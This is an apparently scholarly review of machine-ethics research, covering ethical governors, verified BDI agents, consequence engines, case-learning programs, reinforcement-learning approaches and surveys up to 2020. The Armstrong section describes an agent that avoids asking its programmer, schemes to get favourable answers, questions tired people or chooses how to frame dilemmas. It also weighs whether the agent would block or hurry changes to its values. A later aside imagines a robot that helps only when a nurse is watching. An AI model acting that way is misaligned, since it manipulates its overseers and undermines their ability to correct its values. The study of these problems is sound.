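Rules can also filter a robot's actions. The robot's ordinary software proposes an action, and a separate component checks it against the rules and allows or blocks it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with introducing this idea as the *ethical governor*. Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed it for armed military robots and named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. An action counted as ethical if it complied with the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement.

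When the robot's controller proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the prohibitions, and suppresses the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations, and suppresses the attack if none of them requires it.
4. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would do the least collateral damage. If the damage would still be too great for the military importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and suppresses the attack if no weapon will do.

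The third step makes the governor stricter than the proposal of Bringsjord and colleagues, because it isn't enough for an attack to be permissible.

The Georgia Tech group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. They programmed the drone to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor suppressed the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected every position that would damage either building, then found a position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The attack went ahead because the designers had rated the target important enough to allow limited collateral damage.

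The rules allow that outcome, though many people would not call it ethical. The weapon data were also hypothetical, so the scenarios show how the filter works but not how often it would be right.

### Choosing the least bad plan

The governor can always fall back on not shooting, but an aircraft rolling down a runway without brakes has no neutral option. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) deals with cases like this by building the ethical check into a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. The agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer normally supplies the agent's plans, each of which lists the steps to take when a certain event happens and certain beliefs hold.

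In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the same approach by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, the agent's ordinary plans count as ethical by default because the paper assumes they have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. The agent reasons about ethics only when it has no plan for its goal or its plan has failed. It then asks an external planner for new plans. The planner labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the most ethical.

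In the main example, the brakes of an unmanned aircraft fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Violations are ranked, and a higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with the runway lights (2) |
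| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the worst violation in each plan, and the number of violations matters only if the worst ones are equally serious. Going straight on puts just one concern at risk, but that concern is the most serious, so this plan comes last, and the agent turns left. In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head-on. Breaking a Rule of the Air has rank 2 and hitting another aircraft has rank 4, so the agent would break the rule. The researchers developed these scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

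For this agent, an ethical plan is the least bad one according to a ranking that people have written. The ranking is crude because the agent considers whether a plan violates a concern but not how badly. A bruised ankle and a death both count as collisions with a person, and a route that endangered one worker would rank equal to a route that endangered ten.

The simplicity helps with verification. Dennis and colleagues use *model checking*, in which a program tests whether a logical statement is true in every possible run of a system. In the 2016 paper, they report that they could verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Bringsjord and colleagues want a proof for each action in the imagined hospital, whereas model checking establishes in advance how the agent's program will choose.

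### Simulating the consequences

Few of these ideas reached a physical robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to equip real robots with even limited moral principles, one by the Andersons and one by Winfield's group in Bristol. The Bristol group's *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a *consequence engine*, a simulator in which the robot tries out its possible next moves before making one.

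In one example, a robot and a human are both near a hole. A simulation engine simulates each move and scores the danger to both of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every move leaves the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a slow collision with the human, which scores 4, because every other move lets the human fall. "Ethical" means putting human safety before the robot's own. Winfield and colleagues compare this with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would accept their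 robot as ethical.

The researchers marked out a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. Other robots played the humans. They could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, so the ethical robot, A, could save one by driving into its path and making it swerve. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. Because there were so many moves to score, the researchers replaced the simple rule with a weighted score that drew A towards its goal, and more strongly towards any robot in danger.

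| Trial | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Not stated | A avoided the hole every time |
| A and one "human" | Not stated | A diverted the "human" every time |
| A and two "humans" | 33 | A rescued at least one in about 58% of runs, and both in 9% |

The percentages for the last trial correspond to 19 and 3 runs, so A rescued nobody in 14 runs. The two "humans" started at the same distance from the hole and headed straight for it. When the engine detected danger to both at once, it favoured neither, and A tried to save both but reached neither in time. A did better when small differences in position and starting time made one appear to be in danger first.

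Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not be an engineer's decision. The principle is reasonable, but leaving the rule out was also a decision, and choosing at random would probably have saved somebody in many of those 14 runs.

Winfield then worked with Dennis and Fisher on verifying the consequence engine. For their 2015 paper, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Model checking proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human.

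They therefore proved only that, for each human, whenever the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the human does not fall. When the researchers calculated probabilities with a second tool, they found that the first human never fell and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The second human's falls did not contradict the proof, which covers only cases where the robot believes it has a safe path.

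The team also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and used the model checker to try every combination of four bad outcomes for each. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action, so it does follow its priorities. A later robot controller combined the two lines of work by using a BDI program for the ethical reasoning. The program logs its steps, and the researchers could verify it formally.

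### Conflicts, gaps and mistaken descriptions

Even a correct proof depends on the rules people put in, and those rules may conflict. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, about a surgeon named Jones:

1. Ought(*operate*). Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. Ought(*operate* → *tell*). It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient that he is going to.
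3. Not *operate* → Ought(not *tell*). If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Not *operate*. Jones doesn't operate.

This could happen in any hospital. By the first principle of deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 give Ought(*tell*). Statements 3 and 4 give Ought(not *tell*). By the second principle, these cannot both be true, so the logic produces a contradiction. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that worked alongside Jones could then "prove" that any action was permissible, including *term*. Some deontic logics can handle duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt them for machines.

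The ranked concerns of the BDI agent avoid this collapse, because the agent can violate one concern to respect another, but somebody has to write the ranks correctly. The program listing for the brake-failure example in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* numbers the concerns in the opposite order from the text, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, since the agent in the paper turns left. But if an agent applied the paper's definition to the ranks in the listing, it would drive straight into the manned aircraft, and a model checker could still confirm that it had chosen the "most ethical" plan.

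A missing rule has different effects in different designs. A robot that needs a proof of permission has to stop when its ethical code doesn't cover the situation, which is safe in a corridor but perhaps not in the middle of an operation. The ethical governor permits an attack that some obligation calls for unless a rule prohibits it, so it would permit the bombing of a dam if nobody had written a rule against it. The consequence engine evaluates one action at a time, so, as Dennis and colleagues point out, it cannot detect that an action will lead to a situation in which every further option is bad.

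The description of the situation can also be wrong, even if the rules are complete. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* connects moral competence in robots with the frame problem, the old AI problem of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. If the planner in the brake-failure example overlooks the member of staff, turning right seems to endanger only the aircraft itself, so the agent chooses it over turning left and steers towards a person. The agent has still chosen the most ethical plan according to its beliefs, as the proof guarantees.

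The other systems depend on their inputs in the same way. The governor would not protect a cemetery that was missing from its map, and Arkin's group had to assume that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately in war. The researchers had programmed the hole into the simulation, and an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, so Robot A did not find the hole with its own sensors.

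Some researchers now focus on getting better rules from people who know the setting. Townsend and colleagues introduced a method for collecting social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules for autonomous systems. By April 2026, several groups had proposed ways to translate general principles into such rules. Other researchers use logic to supervise an agent's learned policy.

A SLEEC rule typically names an event, a required response and any exceptions. For the pill robot, one rule might be "when the resident refuses twice, phone the nurse within ten minutes", and another might be "when the resident asks for privacy, contact nobody for an hour". If a resident refuses twice and then asks to be left alone, both rules apply and the robot cannot obey both. Because the rules have an exact form, software can find this conflict before anyone installs the robot. The staff and the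 resident can then add an exception, such as respecting her privacy unless the pill is for her heart.

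## How did learning enter machine ethics before 2020?

Somebody has to put a SLEEC rule into words, but people can often judge a particular case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Some researchers have therefore tried to infer the rule from the judgements. Two articles on programs that learn from moral cases appeared as early as 2006, in the same issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* as the proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues. Reinforcement learning followed about ten years later.

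### A principle from expert verdicts

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents one of these programs, MedEthEx, which advises on a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The pill robot faces much the same choice.

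Each option gets a score for each of three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the greatest satisfaction. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous, and 1 if the worker has some doubt, perhaps because the patient is in pain, badly informed or under pressure from relatives.

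In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die of the infection without it. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for non-maleficence and 2 for autonomy, while trying again to persuade him scores −1 for autonomy. The ethicists judged that accepting is correct, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body.

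W.D. would have multiplied such scores by weights and added them up, but Anderson and colleagues had come to think that weights could not express how duties relate to each other. A weight gives harm the same importance in every case, so weights cannot easily make harm a reason to try again only when the refusal is not fully autonomous. The researchers instead used *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. The rule defines when one action *supersedes*, or is ethically preferable to, another. The antibiotic case supplies a positive example (accepting supersedes trying again) and, with the actions swapped, a negative one.

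Anderson and colleagues report that four of the 18 possible cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. The verdicts came from the project's own ethicist and from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. An ethical action is therefore one that agrees with a rule inferred from expert opinion, and the program has nothing to learn where experts disagree.

### How GenEth changes its mind

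MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a more general program that lets an ethicist add duties while entering cases. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must name a morally relevant difference or use a finer scale.

GenEth uses the example of a car that can take over from its driver. It describes each case by subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not interfere. In the second, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over.

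| Case | Better action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Drifting | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A principle in GenEth is a set of lower bounds on these differences, and learning means raising the bounds:

1. All bounds start at −2, the lowest possible difference, so the principle accepts any action as preferable to any other.
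2. After the first case, the principle must accept (0, 0, 2) and reject the reverse, (0, 0, −2). GenEth raises the bound for autonomy to −1, which does both.
3. The second case breaks this principle, which rejects (0, 2, −2) and accepts its reverse. GenEth adds an alternative. An action is now preferable if it is at least 1 better at staying in the lane, or if it is no more than 1 worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy.

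The third case is a driver speeding to a hospital. It introduces two further duties, to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people, but it already fits the principle, so nothing changes. In the fourth, a bale of hay lies ahead, a vehicle is close behind, and the car should take over because sudden braking would cause a crash. After that case, an action is preferable if it meets any of these conditions:

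- It is at least 1 better at staying in the lane.
- It is at least 1 better at preventing a collision.
- It is no more than 1 worse on lane-keeping and autonomy, and no more than 3 worse at preventing imminent harm.

The Andersons also list a case in which a person is standing in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. The ethicist wants the car to take over. By the paper's scores, leaving the driver in control is equal on lane-keeping, 2 better on autonomy and 2 worse on preventing harm. These differences meet the last condition, so the four-case principle would let the driver run the person over. The Andersons describe verdicts on new cases as provisional, but GenEth would correct this one only after someone had thought of the case and entered it. The scores are also odd, because leaving the driver in control rates −2 for imminent harm in the bale-of-hay case and only −1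 in the pedestrian case.

A reader can at least find the fault, because each condition in the principle can be traced to particular cases. The Andersons want machines to justify their actions using those cases.

### Guarini's network

The other learning article in the 2006 issue was by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who was interested in particularism. He trained a neural network on example dilemmas labelled permissible or impermissible, without giving it a list of duties, and the network then classified new ones. For this network, permissible meant similar to the cases that people had called permissible, based on whatever similarity it had learned in training.

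Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that the network's learned rules were opaque, so it could not easily explain its verdicts. It was also very sensitive to the mix of training cases. If one person appeared in more of the examples than another, the network could learn different moral rules for the two. For example, if a hospital trained such a network mostly on cases about nurses, the network might forbid a nurse to tell a lie that it would allow a doctor to tell, and the staff could not see from its answer that the job title had made the difference.

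### From a verdict to a policy

MedEthEx, GenEth and Guarini's network each produce a judgment about a case that somebody has already described. A robot in a care home faces cases that affect each other. If it asks a resident again at ten past eight, she may be in a worse mood at nine, and after a month of this she may refuse to let it into her room. A system that judged each refusal separately could approve all sixty of that month's repeat requests without anybody noticing the total.

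A policy can account for what each action will lead to over the whole month. Researchers who used reinforcement learning therefore had to ask which policy was ethical and how an agent could find it. They also faced a new problem, because an agent that learns while it acts can influence what it learns.

### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes this problem with a thought experiment from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent thinks that baking people cakes and killing people are equally likely to be good. It can bake one cake or kill three people, but it can first ask its programmer which is right, and it will believe the answer.

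If the agent doesn't ask, it expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from baking and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from killing, so it kills. If it asks, it will bake one cake half the time and kill three people half the time. An agent that judges these future actions by its present, divided values gets

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1.

This is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The mistake is fairly easy to fix. By the time the agent bakes the cake, it will be certain that cakes are good, so it should count the cake at its full value. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

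A subtler version of the problem remains after the repair. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves its values divided and killing still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask, and might scheme to get the answer. Armstrong suggests that a capable agent could question people when they were tired. It could also choose which version of the trolley problem (a standard dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several) to present, because people respond differently to pulling a lever and to pushing a man.

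His remedy is a condition that he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every action *a* and every candidate set of values *u*,

expected probability that *u* is correct after *a* = present probability that *u* is correct.

An agent that expects to be told "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition must also hold given any fact. Otherwise the agent could still avoid a message such as "the right option is the harder one", which favours neither cake nor death on average but would make its work less rewarding.

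Armstrong could not say how to build such an agent, so he also offers a cruder design that is indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent switches from values *u* to values *v*, its new utility is

*v* − (the *v* it expects after the switch) + (the *u* it would have expected without the switch).

If the agent expected 10 from its old values and expects 4 from the new ones, it now counts *v* − 4 + 10, which it expects to come to 10. It would therefore gain nothing by blocking or hurrying the switch. But it also has no reason to seek instruction, and it would give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

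Armstrong treats morality, preferences and values as the same thing, so behaving ethically means maximising whatever utility function the selection process picks. His paper is purely theoretical and does not use reinforcement learning.

### Ethics as a hidden fact

Abel and colleagues brought the problem into reinforcement learning by using a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which some of the state is hidden. The agent assigns probabilities to what the hidden state might be and revises them as it makes observations. They made the correct ethical utility function part of the hidden state. The agent's estimate of its goal can change, but the goal itself stays fixed, so the agent cannot make the goal easier by avoiding information.

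In their version of Cake or Death, asking first is worth 2, as in the repaired calculation, so the best policy is to ask, although an agent that is told "death" will still kill three people.

Their other example is the Burning Room. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route leads through the fire, which destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire but takes more time, and the object burns with probability 0.05. The robot doesn't know whether the person would rather lose the object or the robot, but it can ask, for a penalty of 0.5. The reward for delivering the object is 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 if the person prefers the robot and 5 otherwise.

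The paper gives these values for a room that is on fire, leaving aside the discount on later rewards:

| Policy | Person prefers the object | Person prefers the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6.5 | −11 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask what the person prefers. But if the person is as likely to prefer the object as not, the robot should take the long route, which is worth 5.7, compared with 5.6 for asking. Asking is the best policy only if the robot estimates a chance of between about 63% and 97% that the person prefers the object.

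The figures for the short route also rest on different assumptions. The −11 is correct only if the object is lost when the robot burns (0.7 × −20 + 0.3 × 10), but the 6.5 is correct only if the object still arrives (10 − 0.7 × 5). If the object is lost in both cases, 6.5 becomes −0.5. The long route is then better whatever the person prefers, so there is never a reason to ask.

These slips in the example do not affect the method, which weighs the drawbacks of finding out what is ethical against the benefits. Abel and colleagues value this because it should stop an agent from performing horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are wrong. This safeguard works only if the agent already thinks the experiments might be very wrong. The method is also hard to scale up because finding the best policy is computationally intractable even when the agent has a limited number of steps.

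In theory, "ethical" here means whatever maximises the one true ethical utility function, but in the Burning Room example it means whatever one person wants, even if that person would sacrifice an expensive robot for a can of soda. Abel and colleagues list the choice of teacher, and conflicts between teachers, among their open problems.

### What people normally do

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) wanted to spare designers from having to anticipate every moral situation. The designer of a supermarket robot, for example, should be able to concentrate on the shopping and let the robot learn from data on human behaviour that it ought to help a lost child. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so the data need not come from supermarkets and could be recordings of people jogging or wandering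 about.

Their method, *ethics shaping*, adds an extra reward *H* to the ordinary one. It compares the probability that the agent takes an action with the probability that people take it in the same state:

- *H* = −*c*ₙ × *D* if the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and people almost never take it.
- *H* = *c*ₚ × *D* if the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people nearly always take it.
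- *H* = 0 otherwise.

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the designer chooses the constants *c*ₙ and *c*ₚ. Suppose the care-home robot can either roll over a jigsaw or go round it, and people roll over it 2% of the time. If the robot does so 90% of the time, *D* is about 3.2, and with *c*ₙ = 1 the robot loses 3.2 points. If it has cut this to 10%, *D* is about 0.08 and the penalty almost disappears. This penalty is based on other people's behaviour, unlike the one on the six squares.

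Wu and Lin tested the method with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. In a task named Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It gets 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step before that. The shortest routes take 18 steps, and there are 48,620 of them. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. Neither outcome affects the ordinary reward.

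With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the task about as fast. It comforted more babies than the "humans" in the data did, because reinforcement learning let it plan ahead, while the "humans" reacted only to babies next to them. In two driving tasks, the agent hit fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people stranded in traffic, with about as many collisions as without shaping. It earned slightly less of its ordinary reward in the rescue task.

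The weak point is that no human produced any of the data. For Grab a Milk, Wu and Lin generated random walks that followed two rules, to avoid quiet babies and to comfort crying ones nearby, each with a probability of 0.95. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover moral rules put into the data, but they don't test the interesting assumption that ordinary human behaviour contains such rules.

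Wu and Lin in effect define ethical behaviour as what nearly everybody does and unethical behaviour as what hardly anybody does. This definition puts descriptive ethics to normative use. It works well for hitting cats, which hardly anybody does. But hardly anybody jumps into a river to save a stranger either, so a robot readier to do so than people are would be penalised.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

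Ethics shaping produces a single policy, so a person watching the agent cannot tell whether it is pursuing its task or respecting a norm. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) kept two policies separate and trained an *orchestrator* to choose between them at every step.

Noothigattu and colleagues used the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for eating all the dots, but loses 1 point for every step and 500 if a ghost catches him. He can eat ghosts only while they are "scared", which lasts for 40 frames after he swallows one of two special capsules. They treated eating ghosts as undesirable but did not give the agent this rule.

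The agent learned its reward-seeking policy by playing the normal game. With this policy, it averaged 1675.86 points over 100 games, out of at most 2170. The other policy came from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In the reward function inferred from 100 demonstrations, eating a ghost was about four times as bad as losing the game. With a policy trained on these rewards, the agent averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1268.52 points per game, out of at most 1370 points for a player who eats no ghosts.

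An agent could simply use the constrained policy all the time. Noothigattu and colleagues object that people who demonstrate what not to do may be poor at showing how to score, so the agent would copy their weaknesses as well. The orchestrator learns from a mixture of both aims:

λ × (inferred reward + its expected future value) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + its expected future value).

The designer sets λ between 0 (always play for points) and 1 (always obey the constraint). Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, but almost none when it was above 0.22. The jigsaw results also changed abruptly, at a penalty of 2.

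For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the points-maximising policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to the constrained policy while any ghost was scared, and then switched back. This is sensible, since Pac-Man can break the rule only when a ghost is scared. It is less impressive as a discovery, because the orchestrator's only input, apart from a constant, was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Observers can see which policy is in use at any moment, but not why it selects a particular move.

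The demonstrations were synthetic here too. The researchers would have preferred human players, but they trained an artificial one with a penalty of 1000 for eating ghosts and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore recovered a rule that the researchers had already written as a penalty, and "ghosts eaten" was one of the four features it could use.

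Noothigattu and colleagues treat behaviour as good if it respects the constraints implicit in the demonstrations. These constraints can come from laws, moral values or business guidelines. They had Pac-Man avoid eating ghosts only "for the sake of demonstration". The work appeared again in 2019 under a new title that described it as teaching AI agents "ethical values". *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) comments that Pac-Man is "presumably" meant to be ethical insofar as he doesn't eat ghosts.

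Later researchers named this version of the game Vegan Pac-Man. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaced the ban with a more complex set of norms that require Pac-Man to be benevolent, and he behaved exactly as he had under the ban.

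## What did the surveys published up to 2020 cover?

By the end of 2018, at least three papers had applied reinforcement learning to machine ethics: one by Abel and colleagues, one by Wu and Lin, and one by Noothigattu and colleagues on Pac-Man. Several surveys of machine ethics appeared between 2018 and 2020, and together they include some of this work.

### Surveys of selected works

*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) surveys recent papers from leading AI conferences, including AAAI's, and from well-known journals. It gives no search terms or exclusion criteria. Yu and colleagues write that most earlier surveys dealt with psychological, social and legal questions, and that the last one on technical approaches dated from 2006 and covered only agents that decide alone.

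Their main table sorts 20 publications into four areas.

| Area | Publications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ethical dilemmas | 3 | GenEth |
| Decisions by individual agents | 8 | Ethics shaping |
| Decisions by groups | 5 | A voting system for moral dilemmas |
| Interaction between humans and AI | 4 | Research-ethics principles for AI that tries to influence people |

Wu and Lin's paper on ethics shaping is the only one of the 20 that uses RL, although Yu and colleagues call RL one of the most common ways for AI to make decisions. They liked the division of labour in ethics shaping, which lets people design an ethical RL system without knowing much about ethics. They write that the method learns from "available human behaviour data", but don't mention that Wu and Lin generated the data themselves.

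The voting system is also by Noothigattu and colleagues and is easy to confuse with their Pac-Man paper from the same year. It uses answers from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a malfunctioning self-driving car should spare. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences, merges these models into one, and picks the outcome that the group would prefer. It doesn't learn by trial and error. The table doesn't include the Pac-Man paper or the papers by Armstrong and by Abel and colleagues.

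In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) wanted to show the range of ethical theories and programming techniques in use, and the dilemmas researchers use to test their systems. Vishwanath and colleagues describe the survey as a qualitative analysis of selected works. It covers rules learned from cases, governors, constraints, formal verification, RL and software that can apply several moral theories. Its longest example is a robot by Vanderelst and Winfield that uses a consequence engine to follow Asimov's laws.

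Nallur gives RL one paragraph in the discussion of techniques, based on the work of Abel and colleagues. Nallur sees an advantage in learning because it does not commit the designer to a definite ethical stance. But the designer still has to write ethical utility functions and make sure the agent can observe whatever matters morally. For example, a care-home robot that cannot detect distress cannot learn to avoid causing it. Nallur also thinks the heavy computation limits how complex the agent's situation can be.

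The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Abel and colleagues had already decided that the person's preference should determine what the robot did in the Burning Room. Someone who thought the robot should never enter a burning room, whatever its owner wanted, would have written different utility functions.

Zhong and colleagues name two more surveys that review the field's methods in technical detail, one by Winfield, Michael and others (2019) and one by Cervantes and colleagues (2020). Cervantes and colleagues classify about two decades of artificial moral agents by the strategies and criteria the agents use for ethical problems. Their bibliography includes GenEth and the Bristol group's ethical robot, but not Armstrong, Abel and colleagues, or Wu and Lin.

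### From 706 search results to 49 papers

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues is the best one for counting RL papers, because it explains how each paper got in. Vishwanath and colleagues call it the only systematic review in machine ethics. A systematic review follows a stated procedure, so other researchers can repeat the search and look for what it missed. This one had four steps:

1. The team searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with at least one of seven names for the field or its subject: "machine ethics", "machine morality", "robot ethics", "roboethics", "computational ethics", "artificial morality" and "artificial moral agents". They set no limit on the year of publication.
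2. The searches returned 706 results in total, from 4 in AAAI Publications to 247 in Springer Link. The same paper could turn up in several databases.
3. The team selected 37 results that met their criteria. Another 29 looked promising but failed at least one criterion, so the team used them as leads to related publications.
4. They checked the related work and other papers by the same first authors, and repeated this for each new paper until they found nothing more to add.

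The survey covers 49 papers describing 48 machines. Roughly a dozen of the papers were found by hand. "Friendly AI" was left out of the search terms because work under that name was considered theoretical. The survey came out in December 2020, but its newest systems are from 2018. The oldest, from 1994, is a program that compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

A paper had to meet four requirements to be included. It had to present a working system, a language for ethical cases, or a description detailed enough for others to build from. It had to focus mainly on ethical behaviour. It had to be a conference or workshop paper, a journal article, a book chapter or a technical report, which ruled out whole books, theses and unpublished work. Finally, the system had to be "explicitly sensitive to ethical variables", a phrase that goes back to Moor's account of ethical agents.

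MedEthEx meets the last requirement because it scores every option for harm, benefit and autonomy, but a floor cleaner that treats a toddler and a chair alike does not. Tolmeijer and colleagues accept systems whether the sensitivity comes from rules or from data.

The survey also excluded purely theoretical papers and programs that explore ethics by behaving badly, such as a program that lies. It left out simulations that only observe how ethics emerges among artificial agents, for instance through an evolutionary algorithm, without any validation. Suppose a researcher lets selfish programs compete for food and finds that after a thousand generations they share it. The paper would qualify only if the researcher checked this result against some standard of ethical behaviour. Evolutionary algorithms were acceptable as a technique, and the survey includes a system by Don Howard and Ioan Muntean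 (2017) that uses one to improve neural networks for moral decisions.

The survey's criteria left room for judgement. The survey includes Armstrong's purely theoretical paper, presumably because his formulas counted as enough detail for implementation.

### Mostly top-down

Tolmeijer and colleagues classified each paper by its ethical theory, by its technology, and by non-technical features such as whether it works top-down or bottom-up. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged the ethical theory, and two computer scientists judged the rest. The team then sent the draft to 45 authors whose papers it covered, which few reviewers do. Eighteen replied. Six agreed with the classification and twelve suggested changes, most of them minor. In response, the team changed its classification of six features across four papers.

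The tables have 50 entries, because the Andersons and Armen's 2004 paper appears once for Jeremy and once for W.D. Of these, 30 are top-down, 13 are hybrid and 7 are bottom-up. The technologies are just as lopsided:

| Technology | Entries |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning only | 19 |
| Logical reasoning combined with something else | 14 |
| Optimisation only (a formula scores the actions and the best score wins) | 6 |
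| Learning only | 5 |
| Case-based reasoning only | 3 |
| Probabilistic reasoning only | 1 |
| Other combinations | 2 |

Logic plays a part in 33 of the 50 entries. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that classical AI may have been popular because its rules correspond directly to the rules of deontological ethics. They classify 15 entries as deontological and 9 as consequentialist, which fits this explanation fairly well. Another 12 combine theories, 4 let the user choose one, 2 are particularist, and 8 are "ambiguous" because their papers give too little detail about the theory or take it from outside moral philosophy.

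Such counts depend on judgement too. Asimov's laws look like a list of duties, and Zhong and colleagues list the robot by Vanderelst and Winfield among systems guided by general rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues call the same robot consequentialist because it predicts and scores the outcomes of its actions. Nallur also treats Asimov's laws as a consequentialist framework. Reclassifying a few such cases would change the gap between the two theories but would not make bottom-up systems common.

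No system in the survey relies on virtue ethics alone. Howard and Muntean combine it with particularism, and Thornton and colleagues use it for one part of a self-driving car program's decisions, so that an ambulance receives a smaller penalty than a taxi for a traffic offence. Yu and colleagues' definition of virtue ethics would not have helped an engineer much. They expect a virtuous agent to have an inner drive to be seen favourably by others, and a robot that helps residents only when a nurse is watching would fit that description.

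### How many of the papers use RL?

Tolmeijer and colleagues list RL among their technologies and classify two papers as RL, one by Abel and colleagues and one by Wu and Lin. The other three entries that rely on learning alone use neural networks. They put Armstrong's paper in a different category, although it deals with the same problem as the paper by Abel and colleagues.

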